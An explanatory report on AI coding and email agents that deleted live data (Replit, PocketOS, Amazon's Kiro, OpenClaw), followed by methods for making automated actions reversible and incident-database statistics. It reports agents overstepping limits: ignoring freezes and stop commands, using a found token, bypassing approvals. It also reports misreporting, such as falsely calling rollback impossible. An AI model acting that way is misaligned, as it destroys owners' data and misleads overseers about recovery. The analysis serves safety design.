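According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, it took only hours for some people at the Pentagon to learn that a US strike had hit the school. Michigan could refund a false fraud penalty years later, but the deaths from the missiles could not be undone, even though the error was found the same day.

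## What happens when AI agents change or delete live data?

Within seconds, an AI agent can delete the live data that a company's staff and customers are using. The owner can often recover deleted data, but only if a copy survives and the owner knows about it. In two of the four main cases below, the owner at first had reason to think that recent data was permanently lost, but later recovered it.

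Software teams call the system their customers use "production". They normally build and test changes on separate copies, called development or staging, where a mistake should harm nobody. In both cases where the owner recovered the data, the agent was doing development or staging work when it deleted production data.

### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent more than a week building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. 80 Level reports that the project's instruction file included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent ran a database command anyway, wiping records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

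Most of the dates come from Lemkin's own posts, which appear in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Lemkin calls Replit the most addictive app he has used since childhood |
| 18 July | He posts that the agent has deleted the database |
| 19 July | He posts that a rollback has worked, although the agent had called it impossible |
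| 20 July | He tries to freeze the code again, and the agent breaks the freeze within seconds |

The agent had told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit could not roll databases back. Both statements were false. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That explains why the agent had no reliable basis for an answer, but it gave Lemkin a definite one without telling him that it lacked this information.

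The case therefore combines unchecked acceptance and missing reversal, but unusually, the acceptance came after the deletion. Lemkin never approved the deletion, but he accepted the agent's false statement about recovery, and a working rollback was useless to him while he believed it. According to SaaStr's own account, the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement.

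How much work he lost is less clear. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports that he lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr reports that he had spent 100 hours before the deletion, so the figure for lost work may come from a misreading. He may still have lost some work, because a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint.

Replit had kept development and live data in a single database, which Lemkin had not realised. The company has since separated them and restricts the agent to the development copy by default. According to Replit's documentation, returning to an agent's checkpoint therefore no longer restores live data, and owners have to use a separate recovery tool.

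### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment. When the agent found a mismatched credential, it looked for an access token, a code that lets a program use a service without a password. It found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, which was stored on that volume.

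The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway replied with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts match on the command and the token but differ on the backups and Railway's access controls.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The agent deletes the volume, and Crane alerts Railway's managers on X within ten minutes |
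| 25 April | Rental firms open without recent booking records, and PocketOS falls back on a three-month-old backup |
| 26 or 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
| 28 April | Railway publishes its account and says it now delays all volume deletions by 48 hours |

Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the agent had destroyed them too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer. He did not specify which copy Railway restored. Crane could not see or restore that copy himself, so he depended on Railway staff to restore it.

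Finding someone who could restore the data seems to have taken much longer than restoring it. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Yet more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane's post quotes a reply Cooper had already sent by then, so it is unclear why the restoration did not start sooner.

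Recovering the data could not undo the disruption on the Saturday, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent that day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The database restored from the old backup was also missing PocketOS's newest subscribers, whom the payment company Stripe was still billing.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. He complained that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab says Railway does offer tokens restricted to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. The restrictions he describes limit where a token works, not what it can do, so Crane apparently could not have created one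 that could only change domains.

Railway gave customers who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but it deleted the volume at once when a program sent the same instruction through its programming interface. Railway had designed the interface for scripts that do exactly what an engineer wrote, and AI agents using it had less protection than people using the website.

### Amazon's Kiro

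In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. It affected one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. In early 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the story.

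Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. But the agent had its operator's permissions, and a human error had made those broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. That access let the agent act without the two approvals.

Amazon responded the day after the Financial Times report. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. It called the interruption brief, said no customers had asked about it, and denied that a second event had affected its cloud business.

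The two accounts agree more than Amazon's tone suggests, since both describe overly broad access. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment and gives no alternative to the 13-hour figure. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that nobody had been required to review this change.

Amazon restored the service, but neither account explains how or mentions a backup. The agent may have rebuilt the environment itself, since recreating it was part of the reported solution, or engineers may have had to take over.

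### OpenClaw

Summer Yue is director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, according to PC Gamer. In February 2026 she gave OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini, access to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to.

This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can process at once. She concluded that compaction had removed her instruction.

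Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and a screenshot of her messages. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it once not to do that and twice to stop. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" that would trash every older email not on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes there.

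Her messages probably reached the agent as ordinary conversation and did not interrupt the program running it. A test release by OpenClaw (2026) soon afterwards supports this explanation, since it added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to a list of phrases that abort a run. The phrase must be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything", which Yue sent at 6:02, might still not work. Until a fix in June, even the official stop command had no effect while the agent was compacting a long conversation at a user's request, according to Openclaw Newsletter (2026).

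The agent later wrote that it had binned or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Archived emails stay in the account, and Gmail normally keeps binned ones for 30 days. So Yue could probably have retrieved them, but it is unclear whether she did.

### Two weaker reports from autumn 2026

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere because it had lost the finished edit. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the whole project. According to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it did not know about any AI involvement.

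TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backup had failed, so editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage, which survived. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the premiere moved to 2027.

TV4 confirms the loss and the failed backup. The claim that an AI agent was involved rests on unnamed sources, and TV4 explicitly denies it, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). A broadcaster might prefer not to admit that it or its contractor had let an agent run unchecked on a server, but admitting to human error and a broken backup is also embarrassing. Unless better evidence appears, the incident should not count as an AI failure.

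The evidence for the second report is even weaker. In September a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* presents the story as an allegation. A computer can easily delete files that fast, which makes the story possible but doesn't confirm it.

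### Instructed and enforced limits

An instructed limit is a rule that someone writes for a model to follow, such as a developer's request that an agent not delete records. An enforced limit is one that a separate program applies whatever the model produces, as when a database rejects a delete command because the agent's account lacks permission.

The table compares the four main cases.

| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro | OpenClaw |
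|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction given** | Change nothing without permission | Do a staging task, without guessing or running destructive Git commands | Make certain changes (details not public) | Suggest deletions, then wait |
| **Permission held** | Access to the live database | A token for the whole hosting account | Its operator's access, set too wide | Power to bin and archive email |
| **Approval step** | Written request only | None for the command it used | Two-person sign-off, bypassed | Written request only |
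| **Time to damage** | Seconds, by the agent's account | Nine seconds | Not public | Minutes |
| **Location of backup** | Replit's own checkpoints | With the live data, and off-site | Not public | Probably the email account's bin and archive |
| **Outcome** | Data restored in about a day | Data restored in two to three days | Service restored after a reported 13 hours | Hundreds of emails moved, recovery unclear |

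In three of the cases, the rule meant to protect the data was only an instruction to the agent, and it failed in a different way each time. Lemkin's agent violated an instruction in its project file. Yue's agent had apparently lost the instruction. At PocketOS, the rule did not clearly cover the action. The passage the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive Git commands, and deleting a storage volume is not a Git command. A broader rule against guessing did apply, but it left the model to judge what counted as a guess. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

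Repeating an instruction to an agent does not enforce it. Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, although accounts differ on which actions he had warned it about.

Even a small chance that an agent will disobey an instruction adds up over many occasions, as the chance of error does over unreviewed steps. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignoring a written ban on deletion each time deleting something would seem to help with its task, the chance of at least one forbidden deletion over 2,000 independent occasions is about 86%.

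Enforced limits fail too. In the Kiro case, Amazon had a sign-off, but someone had configured the access wrongly. Crane also describes a failure of Cursor's Plan Mode, which is meant to stop an agent from changing anything until the user approves. In December 2025 an agent deleted files despite an instruction to halt, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the software enforced the mode. Railway's 48-hour delay worked on its website but did not exist on the route the agent took.

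The advantage of an enforced limit is that people can test it. A developer can log in with the agent's credentials, try to delete a worthless file and see whether the system refuses. The developer has to repeat the test for every route to the data, but the result does not depend on how a model interprets an instruction. Tests of an instructed limit are less conclusive because the model may behave differently in a situation the tests did not include. Yue had in effect tested her instruction for weeks, but only on an inbox too small to trigger compaction.

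### Access wider than the task

All four agents could do more than their tasks seem to have required. Yue's agent only had to read emails to suggest which to delete. Replit's agent was developing an application but could alter the application's live data. PocketOS's agent was working on a staging task, and the token it found worked across the whole account.

Narrower access would have prevented at least some of these losses, but it would also have limited what the agents could do. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to her email, she would have had to delete the unwanted messages herself or grant more access after approving the list. Some tasks also require dangerous permissions. If Kiro's job did involve replacing part of an environment, it needed permission to delete that part, and a narrower role might only have reduced the damage.

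Nobody had given PocketOS's agent the token. A company can set an agent's permissions carefully and still leave a more powerful credential in a file the agent can read, so the agent's real access includes every credential it can find. A customer in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* blamed Crane and wrote that others should be fine if they don't keep such a key "in a random file". This advice is sensible, but people can't follow it unless they know which keys are dangerous, and Crane thought his could only change domains.

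### Was the model, the operator or the platform at fault?

To compare these explanations, we can change one part of each story at a time and ask whether the loss would still have happened.

A more careful model would have prevented the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, because nobody had asked for them. Crane rejects the argument that a better model would have solved the problem, saying he was already paying for the most capable one available and had given it explicit safety rules. OpenClaw is less clearly a case of model fault. If the software removed Yue's instruction and failed to pass on her messages in time, even a perfectly obedient model could have continued.

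The agents' explanations are poor evidence of what went wrong inside the models. Lemkin and Crane each asked for an explanation and received a dramatic confession, which news reports then quoted. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had destroyed "months of work", although the project was little more than a week old. It had also been wrong about the rollback. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it, so a log of the commands it ran is more reliable.

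Operators also made mistakes. Yue called hers a "rookie mistake" and said success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. Crane had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway's documentation contained the warning about deleting volumes. But operator error explains less when the danger was hard to see. Lemkin had never imagined that his preview and his live application shared one database, and Railway admits that its token process was confusing.

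Amazon's defence is harder to assess because Amazon employed the operator, made the agent and ran the platform, so "user error" moves the blame from one part of the company to another. Amazon argues that any tool could have caused the outage. An engineer with the same access could indeed have deleted the environment, but may have been much less likely to do so. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's customers, that a person knows production and staging mean different things even when the software treats them alike, and an agent often does not. Amazon's statement does not include the figures needed to settle the question, which are how often engineers and agents with equal access cause such outages.

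Changes to the platforms would have prevented or reduced most of the harm. With separate databases, Replit's agent could not have reached the live records. If Railway had delayed deletions by programs, as it did deletions by people, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself that afternoon. If OpenClaw had recognised "Do not do that" as a stop command, Yue might have lost one minute's worth of emails instead of three minutes' worth or more.

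After the incidents, Replit, Railway, OpenClaw and Amazon changed their software or access rules. This is only weak evidence that the platforms were the main cause, because a hosting company can change its deletion rules in days but cannot retrain another company's model. The parties also had reasons to deflect blame. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI", Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and Amazon, which makes Kiro, blamed access settings. By the time Railway recovered the data, Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

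A platform's claims about its safeguards also need checking. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's AI agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that the agent had deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. The report is unverified, and the incident may have happened before Railway added the safeguard.

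The three explanations are compatible, because a loss may need several faults at once. At PocketOS, the model tried to delete something without being asked, the company had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and Railway carried out the command immediately. Removing any one of these faults would probably have prevented the loss, so asking which one someone can remove most reliably is more useful than dividing the blame into percentages. A delay before deletion helps whether the mistake comes from a model, a tired engineer or a faulty script. If TV4's account of its lost season is right, no AI agent was involved, and a working backup would still have saved the edit.

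## How can automated actions be made reversible?

An organisation can make many automated actions reversible by saving a copy of whatever an action will change and delaying the effects that reach other people. It has to set up both before the action runs, because it can't copy a file after deleting it.

### A seven-step procedure

The dental practice's software, which turns voicemails into diary changes, could work like this:

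1. **Classify the action.** The software sorts its proposed changes by how hard they are to undo. It can easily put back a diary entry, but it cannot take back a text message.
2. **Save the prior state.** It copies the appointments it is about to change.
3. **Confirm the save.** It reads the copy back and stops if anything is missing.
4. **Act on a small part first.** It updates one dentist's diary before the others.
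5. **Hold the final effects.** Until 5 p.m., it keeps the texts in a queue and does not offer the free slots to the waiting list.
6. **Check the outcome.** A receptionist plays the recordings behind the cancellations.
7. **Restore or compensate.** The software puts back a wrongly deleted appointment if nobody has acted on the change. Otherwise, the practice offers the patient something else.

The patient who was only running late would have kept her slot if the receptionist had played her message before 5 p.m. Without that check, the delay would have achieved nothing. The delay also means that people on the waiting list hear about real cancellations later, when they may no longer be free.

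*Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents, requires the system to save the prior state before any destructive action. This rule covers only what the system itself controls.

### Delays, versions and backups

Soft deletion hides data immediately but erases it only after a set period, while delayed execution postpones the whole action. If Railway had soft-deleted PocketOS's database, the car rental firms could still have lost access until someone restored it. Delayed execution would have kept their systems running until the deletion took effect.

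The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than people usually take to notice a mistake. If people notice 60% of wrong deletions within two days and 95% within 30, a two-day delay leaves 40% of the mistakes permanent and a 30-day delay leaves 5%. With the 30-day delay, however, the company has to store deleted data 15 times as long.

A deletion delay also needs a safe default. In code that Abdelwahab published, Railway's function deleted a volume immediately if the delay setting was off or if the request lacked certain details, such as the user's identity. A safer function would refuse an incomplete request. Customers must also be able to see that they can recover their data. Tom's Hardware reported that, after the PocketOS deletion, Railway said it would stop its backups from appearing unavailable.

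Vanlightly recommends considering versioned data, append-only logs, and journaling. Versioned data keeps the old version of a record whenever someone changes it. Entries in an append-only log are never erased, so people correct a mistake by adding a new entry, as an accountant does in a ledger. In journaling, a system records each operation before carrying it out. Even if a journal cannot restore anything by itself, a person can use it to find what to repair.

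A backup is separately held only if the agent's account cannot change or delete it. Restoring a backup discards all changes made since it was taken, so it is better to fix everyday mistakes from saved versions and use backups when a disaster has destroyed those versions too.

The first stage of a staged release must be large enough to reveal a fault. If a fault affects one action in 1,000, a trial of 100 actions has about a 10% chance of showing it, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

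Some agents rewrite their own instructions or tools, and these changes can also be released in stages. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes freezing each new version, testing it on fresh cases, and releasing it to a limited extent before making it permanent. Lonkar has simulated the statistical test but has not tried the method on a real agent.

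### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for the first step of the procedure, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for irreversible ones.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the prior state exactly | Committing a new version of some files in Git | Act, then notify |
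| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | Sending content to an outsider | Never act alone |

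An R1 action must meet all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to write it back, and no effect on outsiders. An audit log may meet only the first. Creating a database table is only R2 because deleting the table can leave a trace.

The boundary between R2 and R4 depends partly on money. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which uses its own classification, counts an action as irreversible if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. A large company might accept a $5,000 cancellation fee that could ruin a traveller, so the same booking could belong to different classes for different users.

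An action's class also depends on the software. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts in three browsers, closed the tabs and reopened them with the browser's own command. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in plain text boxes, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved drafts in a rich text editor. Closing a tab therefore has no single correct class, so an organisation has to test recovery in its own set-up.

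### How well the classification works

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that can't change anything, and 115 in R4. The R4 tools are 21% of the total but 57% of the 203 that can change something.

Agents that can take irreversible actions may do so rarely, because they may use harmless tools much more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents using its models and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

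Sufi then reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings (51%) matched the original classification. Sufi agreed with 58 of 68 labels in R0 and R4, but with only 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi kept only one at R1 and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. R1 lets an agent change something first and tell people afterwards, so a wrong R1 label is especially risky.

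The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the 51% understates agreement across all tools. Weighting each class by its actual size gives about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the original labels were drafts and the reviewer was a co-author who had seen the AI's suggestions. Some disagreements came from an unclear rule about whether an incidental notification to an outsider counts as disclosure.

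Waghmare and Sufi also replayed records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs to count how often their system would request approval. It would have done so 1.57 times per run, or for about one action in five. A much simpler rule, which requires approval for any action that changes something, gave the same rate. Someone who ran 50 such tasks a day would see almost 80 requests. People approving an agent's commands miss most of the dangerous ones even when they see fewer requests than that.

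Of the 29 recorded attack runs where the researchers could identify the harmful action, the system would have paused all of them, while the simpler rule would have paused 18. All 11 extra pauses came from treating web page visits as possible data leaks. When the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, the system did no better than the simpler rule.

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they have not shown that their labels are correct or that their system reduces harm. All the recorded runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replaying those runs cannot show what a person or agent would have done after a pause. The recovery tests used small artificial files and databases, and did not include two people making changes at the same time.

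### Undoing an edit after someone else has edited

Suppose an agent wrongly rewrites the first paragraph of a dental practice's instructions at 9 a.m. At 10, a colleague corrects the emergency phone number in the second paragraph. At 11, someone notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy from before 9, which also brings back the wrong phone number.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit after a colleague has changed the same file. The first restored the saved original unconditionally. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the original with the agent's version to find the agent's change, and the agent's version with the current file to find the colleague's. The program can then reverse the agent's change and keep the colleague's.

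| Colleague's later edit | Restore unconditionally | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Separate paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

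The researchers repeated each test with four types of text file and got the same result each time. They also ran a test with no saved copy available, and the system withheld the agent's edit.

The three-way merge did best, but it compares text rather than meaning. If the colleague wrote "follow the steps above", removing the agent's steps could make that instruction wrong even though the edits do not overlap. Leaving the file alone is also dangerous because the agent's mistake stays in place. If that mistake is a wrong drug dose, the program should warn readers immediately and ask a person to resolve the conflict.

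An undo command can remove someone else's work. In one of the Git tests, a colleague committed a change after the agent did. The usual undo command went back one step, which took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. A check prevented this by blocking the undo when the agent's commit was no longer the latest.

Reversing an action also requires choosing how far back to go, even if nobody else has changed anything since. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, saved a checkpoint before every action and had a language model look for the latest one that would remove the fault, because going back further would have discarded good work. The agent also kept notes on its failed attempt to make repeating the mistake less likely. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points, but only on benchmarks whose whole environment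 could return to an earlier state.

### A trip that fails at the third booking

Compensating actions can help when an organisation cannot simply restore the prior state. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed long database operations that held on to data and delayed shorter ones. They proposed splitting such an operation into a saga, a series of steps with compensating actions. Other work can run between the steps, and the database guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions amend the partial result.

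Suppose an AI agent is booking a trip. It books a flight and a hotel, but no rental car is available.

| Step | Result | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight for $400 | Succeeds | Cancel for a $400 refund |
| Book a hotel for $300 | Succeeds | Cancel for a $270 refund |
| Rent a car | Fails | None |

The agent works backwards, cancelling the hotel first and then the flight. The traveller loses the hotel's $30 fee, so the saga limits the damage but doesn't fully restore the prior state.

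Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software engineers, describes a customer who has booked three flights but cannot get a room at the chosen hotel. It recommends offering another hotel and letting the customer decide whether to cancel. The customer might prefer to keep the bookings and take a train.

Compensating actions can also fail, for example if a hotel's website is down. Microsoft advises recording how far the process has got, making each action safe to repeat, and alerting a person if repeated attempts fail. It also recommends leaving irreversible steps until every important check has succeeded. A travel agent should therefore send the "your trip is confirmed" message last.

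### Compensation by AI agents

AI agents complicate sagas because they choose their steps as they go, so a programmer cannot list every possible sequence in advance. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs each operation with a compensating one and records which operations depend on others. If a flight is cancelled, the system can use this record to find the hotel and train bookings that depended on it.

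*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays effects an agent cannot undo. The system makes hotel and flight reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but queues the confirmation email until the whole booking succeeds. In a test, it held back all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones.

This gate works only if someone has correctly labelled the email as irreversible. It also does not check the email's content unless a developer adds a separate check. Without that check, if the booking succeeds, the system will send the email even if the agent has written the wrong date in it.

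Mohammadi and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random 30% of the time in simulated customer-service work. Their system completed 57% of 30 tasks cleanly, while six alternatives, including ordinary saga compensation, each completed at most 7%. However, a simpler method that restored checkpoints and replayed the work completed 53%, only one task fewer. The gate's main advantage over that method is that it can stop an irreversible message before it is sent.

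*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* describes a program that logs every tool an agent uses and looks for another tool that undoes its effect, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If an action fails, the program retries it, then looks for an alternative, and as a last resort undoes the logged actions in reverse order.

The researchers tested this by asking agents to book flights for three people and making the third booking fail, so that they had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and ordinary agents in none. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, every method failed all three times. Three runs are too few to show that the more capable model is worse at this, but they do show that using a more capable model doesn't guarantee recovery.

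RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a way to reverse them. This is dangerous because the most harmful actions often cannot be reversed. It is safer to treat an unknown tool as R4 unless a trusted description shows otherwise, as Waghmare and Sufi do.

### Correcting official decisions

A government agency can also delay execution by pausing enforcement while someone appeals. Suppose it demands $1,000 from each of 1,000 people, 300 of whom owe nothing. Everyone appeals, and the appeals take six months. If the agency collects first, it holds $300,000 it isn't owed until the appeals are decided. If it waits, it gets the $700,000 it is owed six months late, which costs it $17,500 at 5% annual interest, plus any debts it can no longer collect. If it collects first, the people it wrongly charged could lose far more than interest if paying makes them miss their rent.

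Some people would appeal just to gain time, but the agency could discourage this by charging interest on debts that turn out to be valid. A more serious weakness is that the pause protects only people who appeal. In Michigan, many people did not learn of the fraud accusations in time to appeal. An agency should therefore confirm that a person has received the notice before it starts to collect.

When an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the agency should find everyone else the rule affected. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, but each ruling corrected only one person's debt. If an agency wrongly charges 10,000 people and repays only the 8% who appeal successfully, it keeps money from the other 9,200.

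To trace the others, the agency needs to record the data and the version of the rule behind each decision at the time it makes the decision. Ding and colleagues recommend a similar record for the actions of AI agents.

The agency can then correct the decisions without waiting for complaints, as Britain's tax authority did when it restored some child benefit payments automatically. But restoring old records can erase later changes, as it did in the file experiment. If a claimant has had another child since the mistake, the agency should recalculate the benefit without the faulty rule rather than return to last year's amount.

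After correcting the debt, the agency may also need to cancel a penalty, return a tax refund it took and withdraw the person's name from a debt collector. These are compensating actions, like those in a saga. A mass correction can contain its own mistakes, so an agency could make refunds automatically but have staff check any case where the new calculation would take more money from someone.

### Actions that nothing can undo

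None of these methods can reverse a death or a lasting injury, or make someone forget confidential information. An organisation can sometimes make a disclosure harmless afterwards, for example by changing a password that an agent has posted publicly. This doesn't work for information that can't be changed, such as a patient's medical history.

Stronger checks are worth more before actions whose harm cannot be undone later. Suppose that one in every 1,000 emails from a medical practice sends a patient's records to the wrong person and does $10,000 of harm. The average loss is $10 per email, so a $2 check that catches half of the mistakes saves $5. If the practice could reverse 95% of the harm, the average loss would be only 50 cents, and the same check would save 25 cents, which is less than it costs.

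*Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world. The person approving also needs independent evidence. For example, before the dental practice emails a patient's records, a receptionist could compare the address with the one the patient gave in person.

Briefly delaying an automated action gives people time to check it. When there is no time for this, as with a car's automatic emergency brake, the manufacturer has to check the system before selling the car.

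## How strong is the evidence that these patterns recur?

Public records contain well over a hundred cases in which nobody noticed an AI system's error before it affected other actions or people, and dozens in which the people affected could not get the damage repaired. These cases are strong evidence that both patterns recur, but much weaker evidence of how common they are, because the records come mainly from news stories, which rarely cover AI that works or mistakes that someone catches in time.

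### The 695-incident study

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, searched 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. After reading the sources, they excluded 255 that did not involve a real agent, an actual failure, or a breakdown between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026, including some with chatbots and voice assistants, because the researchers define "agent" broadly.

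The researchers read 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or a quarter of the total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions probably affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and one incident could have several. Two of them independently labelled 139 incidents to test their agreement. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.74 and 0.93 on the failure modes and 0.95 on autonomy. These scores are high, but the two labellers had helped write the definitions over more than sixteen rounds of revision, so outsiders might agree less. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, reports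 agreement of only 0.67 on its failure modes and treats the findings that depend on them as provisional.

Four of the 12 modes concern noticing, stopping or repairing a failure. A person took part in each step of the low-autonomy incidents, while in the high-autonomy incidents the agent made and carried out decisions and people only delegated, approved or observed.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | High-autonomy share |
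|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 | 25% |
| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 | 90% |
| People tried to stop it or hand over to a human, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 | 40% |
| Those affected could not undo or correct it, or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 | 48% |
| **All incidents in the study** | **695** | **453** | **242** | **35%** |

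High-autonomy incidents make up 35% of all cases in the study but 90% of those without time to intervene. The definitions partly explain this difference, since a person who takes part in every step can usually refuse the next one. Unnoticed errors are less common in high-autonomy incidents, perhaps because a deleted database is harder to overlook than a false footnote.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often each failure happens in use. They draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing old products with new ones.

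The counts also don't measure how often unchecked acceptance and missing reversal occur together. Because the modes overlap, anywhere from none to all 42 of the unrepaired cases could also involve an unnoticed error. Even when an error went unnoticed, someone may have checked the output and missed it.

### Errors in the incident records

Researchers who classify incidents from press reports can repeat the reports' mistakes. Wang and colleagues write that more than 170 Lovable applications shipped with an inverted access check. They seem to have conflated Palmer's scan of many applications with Khan's later discovery of an inverted check in only one. They also say that OpenClaw irreversibly deleted emails from Summer Yue's inbox, although she could probably have retrieved them.

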